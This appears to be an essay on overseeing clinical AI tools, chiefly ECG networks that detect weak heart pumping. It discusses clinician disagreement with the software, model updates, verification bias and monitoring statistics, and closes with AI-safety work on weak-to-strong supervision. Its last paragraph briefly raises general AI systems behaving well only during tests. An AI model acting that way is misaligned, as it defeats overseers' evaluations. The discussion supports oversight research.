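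Oversight is hardest when the doctor disagrees with the AI's output. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) examine three proposals: that the doctor should defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask another doctor. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to watch and wait. Pozzi and colleagues argue that no single rule fits such cases, partly because the doctor has information that the software lacks, such as the patient's bad experience with these drugs. The doctor and the software may also both be wrong, or both partly right.

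Their analysis suggests using a scan to check a signal that no one can see. If doctors overruled every output they couldn't confirm by looking, they would discard the warnings that make the ECG tool useful. A second cardiologist who looks at the same tracing adds little. The doctor and the software have different evidence, and a scan can show whether a warning is correct without anyone deciding which of them has more authority.

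Conditions can also change after a model has passed its tests. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a cancer is, and a district where a toxic factory has made serious cancers common. The algorithm rightly treats doubtful scans from that district as serious. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still treats such scans as serious, and some patients have operations they don't need. These patients look like successes, because their tumours never harm them. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only a randomised trial would reveal the overtreatment.

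Retraining a model on recent data may fix such a problem, but it can create others. Hatherley describes two patients with identical symptoms and histories who receive different diagnoses because someone updated the software between their visits. The later diagnosis isn't necessarily right. Such patients could also receive different diagnoses at two hospitals whose copies of the model have learned from different local data. Doctors also learn from experience when to rely on a system, and an update can make that experience misleading.

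An update can introduce new errors without changing a tool's overall accuracy. Suppose an old version of an ECG tool detects 845 of 1,000 people with weak hearts. A new version also detects 845, but it misses 60 whom the old one caught and catches 60 whom the old one missed. Sensitivity hasn't changed, but the 60 newly missed people would receive false reassurance. A hospital could find such cases by running both versions on the same stored ECGs. One remedy that Hatherley discusses, update compatibility, aims to avoid new errors on cases the old version got right.

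Durán's account leaves room for this objection, because it counts an algorithm as reliable only if people have maintained it after building it. Durán and Jongsma had already acknowledged that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Their *Response to our reviewers* (2021) adds that trust comes in degrees and can draw on new kinds of evidence. These answers are reasonable, but they make the justification for relying on a model depend on continued testing, so a hospital that stops testing gradually loses that justification.

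### Reasons a patient can use

Bjerring and Busch argue that patients need reasons as well as accurate results. They imagine a network that uses hundreds of facts about each patient to predict an aggressive breast cancer better than any doctor. It gives a patient called Mary a 92% risk. She asks why, and her doctor can only say that the network has an excellent record. The network then ranks removing both breasts far above the hormone treatment she would prefer. The doctor can describe the side effects of each, but can't tell her why the hormones would probably fail in her case.

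Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors need to explain what the possible treatments would mean for the patient, not how the algorithm works. Software could list several treatments with their risks, and the patient could choose among them. This protects Mary's right to choose, but it doesn't give her the explanation she asked for, and that explanation might affect her choice. In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue for a standard that fits her question better, that people need to understand why a decision is correct, which is different from seeing how a program arrived at it.

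When a tool flags weak pumping, a confirmatory test can supply that understanding. The flag only has to justify a painless scan, and it is enough that the tool finds many weak hearts that doctors miss. If the scan shows an ejection fraction of 18%, the doctor can use that measurement to explain the treatment. A patient with a worrying retinal score can likewise have a standard risk assessment, which may point to smoking or high blood pressure. Mary's case is harder because her doctor has no further test and the proposed treatment is drastic. A patient's claim to an explanation is stronger when the doctor can confirm less and the treatment could do more harm.

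Opaque software can also contain value judgments that patients would want to discuss. Véliz and colleagues mention assumptions about how much pain is tolerable or how much a longer life is worth. A screening tool's threshold reflects a similar judgment about how many false alarms people should accept for each case found. Anumana's tool reports only whether it detected a low ejection fraction, so a patient who especially fears a missed diagnosis can't find out whether the score was just below the threshold. Showing the score would help, even if nobody can explain how the network produced it.

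### A blood test also reads what no one perceives

A doctor can't see cholesterol in a blood sample, and few doctors could explain in detail how the laboratory's machine measures it. Bjerring and Busch consider this comparison with AI and reply that someone can explain how a blood test works, while no expert can usefully explain how a complex neural network reached its output.

Laboratories can also check their machines in a way that has no equivalent for an ECG network. As *Calibration* explains, staff measure samples with known concentrations of a substance and plot the machine's signal against them. If samples with 100, 200 and 300 units give signals of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, then a signal of 0.5 from a patient's blood means a concentration of 250 units. Ideally, an unbroken chain of comparisons links each known sample to an international reference, though many laboratories don't yet have such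 a chain.

A blood test measures a known substance, so laboratory staff can add a measured amount to a sample and see whether the result rises as it should. They can also add other substances to find out which ones interfere. Researchers cannot run the same checks on a network that detects a low ejection fraction, because they cannot lower a patient's ejection fraction by ten points and leave everything else unchanged. They can only compare people with weak and normal hearts, who also differ in age, build and other illnesses, and the network may be responding to any of these.

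This difference matters less for blood tests that doctors use to detect disease. A heart under strain releases a hormone called BNP into the blood. A laboratory can calibrate its measurement of BNP, but a doctor who infers heart failure from a high level relies on statistics from earlier patients, and kidney disease can also raise the level. An ECG network infers disease directly from the tracing, without measuring a known substance, so all the evidence for it is statistical. Doctors commonly treat a high BNP level as a reason to order an echocardiogram, and the comparison supports using the network's flag the same way.

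### Overseeing the system

When clinicians can't see a signal, much of the oversight has to happen away from the individual patient. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) describes how a hospital could do this for an ECG tool that detects weak pumping of the heart. Before using the tool, the hospital tests it on local patients and equipment and estimates how many echocardiograms it will lead to for each case found. A named clinician takes responsibility for the tool, staff record every version of the software, and nobody diagnoses or treats heart failure based on a flag alone. Ngwu also wants hospitals to track false alarms and missed cases.

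Missed cases are the hardest to track, because hospitals seldom scan people whom the tool has not flagged. *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* compared a tool's outputs with echocardiograms for all 1,007 patients, so the missed cases are known:

| | Weak pumping | No weak pumping |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 84 | 255 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 653 |

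The tool detected 84 of 99 weak hearts, a sensitivity of 85%. If doctors had scanned only the 339 patients it flagged, they would have found only those 84, and its sensitivity would have appeared to be 100%. Their records would have been the same if the tool had missed 60 weak hearts instead of 15, for a true sensitivity of 58%.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes this error as a form of verification bias. It is common in screening. For example, doctors recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood level of a protein called PSA is above a threshold. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out that doctors therefore know little about how many of the other men have cancer.

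A hospital can estimate the missed cases by scanning a random sample of unflagged patients:

estimated missed cases = cases found in the sample × (unflagged patients / unflagged patients scanned)

If the hospital in this example scanned 200 of its 668 unflagged patients, it would expect to find four or five weak hearts, but two or seven would not be surprising. Finding two would imply about 7 missed cases among all 668 and a sensitivity of 93%, while finding seven would imply about 23 missed cases and a sensitivity of 78%. Statistical corrections work badly with so few missed cases, so the hospital would have to collect results over a long period before drawing conclusions. It could find more missed cases per scan by sampling more heavily among people who scored just below the threshold, as long as it adjusted for the uneven sampling and still scanned some people with very low scores.

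Flagged patients need random sampling too. When doctors decide whom to scan, they are likely to choose the patients who already worry them, which makes the flags look more accurate than they are. Random scanning is easy to justify for weak heart pumping because an echocardiogram is painless, but it would be much harder to justify if the confirmatory test were a biopsy.

Hospitals can also set alarms for changes in the data. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a method from manufacturing in which staff define a normal range for a figure and investigate any value outside it. If a tool usually flags 218 of 1,000 ECGs a month, chance gives a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.218 × 0.782), or about 13. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off below 179 or above 257 flags. That would probably catch a new ECG machine that doubled the number of flags. It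 would not catch a fall in sensitivity from 84.5% to 70%, which reduced the flags only to 206 in the earlier example. Such an alarm can supplement random scans but can't replace them.

Alarms based on accuracy work only if the correct answer is known soon after the output. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* rejects them for mammograms for this reason, and proposes comparing the distribution of current results with a known earlier distribution. One way is to divide the scores into bands and add up the smaller of the two periods' shares in each. Suppose 60% of scores were low, 25% medium and 15% high last year, and the shares are now 45%, 30% and 25%. The overlap is 45 + 25 + 15, or 85%. A retinal risk score could have such an alarm from its first month, but the alarm would show only that something had changed. The cause might be a faulty camera or simply older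 patients.

Oversight protects patients only if someone can act on the findings. Ngwu argues that the people in charge need the information and the authority to restrict, pause or withdraw a tool, and that the hospital should set the criteria for doing so in advance. For example, the hospital could stop using the tool for patients with left bundle branch block while continuing to use it for others. If no one has that authority, doctors may keep receiving flags that the quality team already knows are unreliable.

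System-level oversight still leaves individual patients at risk. While the hospital is collecting its sample, people whose weak hearts the tool misses may receive no warning, and for a small group of patients there may never be enough evidence to judge the tool. Doctors therefore need to order a scan when a patient's symptoms call for one, whatever the tool's output.

### Supervising AI that exceeds its supervisors

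AI safety researchers study a more general version of this problem, which is how people can train and check systems that are better than they are at a task. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* is one line of this work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers had a weaker model label examples and trained a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. The weaker model stood in for a human supervisor. They measured how much of the gap the stronger model closed:

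gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

A student model can become more accurate than its teacher when the teacher's mistakes have no pattern. Suppose cardiologists mislabel one ECG in five at random. A network trained on thousands of their labels can't predict the random mistakes, so it may learn the rule behind the correct labels and become more accurate than the cardiologists. But if the cardiologists all miss the disease in the same kind of patient, the network will tend to learn to miss it too. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes mathematically that the teacher's accuracy and calibration limit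 the student, and that too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student copy the teacher's errors.

The same paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a student predicting a number improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Disagreement with an expert is therefore not in itself a sign that a model is wrong, but it is a sign that the model is right only if someone can show that the assumptions hold.

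Consistency checks look for outputs that can't all be correct, so the supervisor doesn't need to know the right answer. If a network gives a patient a 90% chance of having a weakly pumping heart based on one ECG and a 10% chance based on another taken five minutes later, at least one output is misleading. Images of a person's left and right eyes should lead to the same predicted sex, and a five-year risk should never be lower than a two-year risk for the same event. Hospitals could run these checks cheaply and without waiting for outcomes. But passing them proves little, because a model that gave every patient the same output would also pass.

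The comparison with medicine is closest where no independent answer is available in time. Doctors face this problem with a retinal risk score or the Taiwanese mortality alert, and radiologists face it when they wonder whether race affected a score. Researchers face it too when they claim that a network detects heart disease before ultrasound can, because they can't settle that claim at the time with the ultrasound that supplied the training labels.

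Detecting weak pumping that is already present is, in most respects, a poor comparison for supervising an AI system on a task that nobody can score independently. The cardiologist is worse than the network at reading the ECG, but an echocardiogram can show weak pumping without relying on either of them. Researchers trained the network on echocardiogram results, which are stronger evidence than the ECG, and a hospital can check the network's result with a new echocardiogram.

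These classifiers also don't pursue aims of their own. Researchers who supervise more general systems have to consider that a system with such aims might behave well only during tests. An ECG network only turns a tracing into a score. Unless the software changes, it gives the same tracing the same score in a test as in a clinic, so a random sample of patients is a fair test of it.
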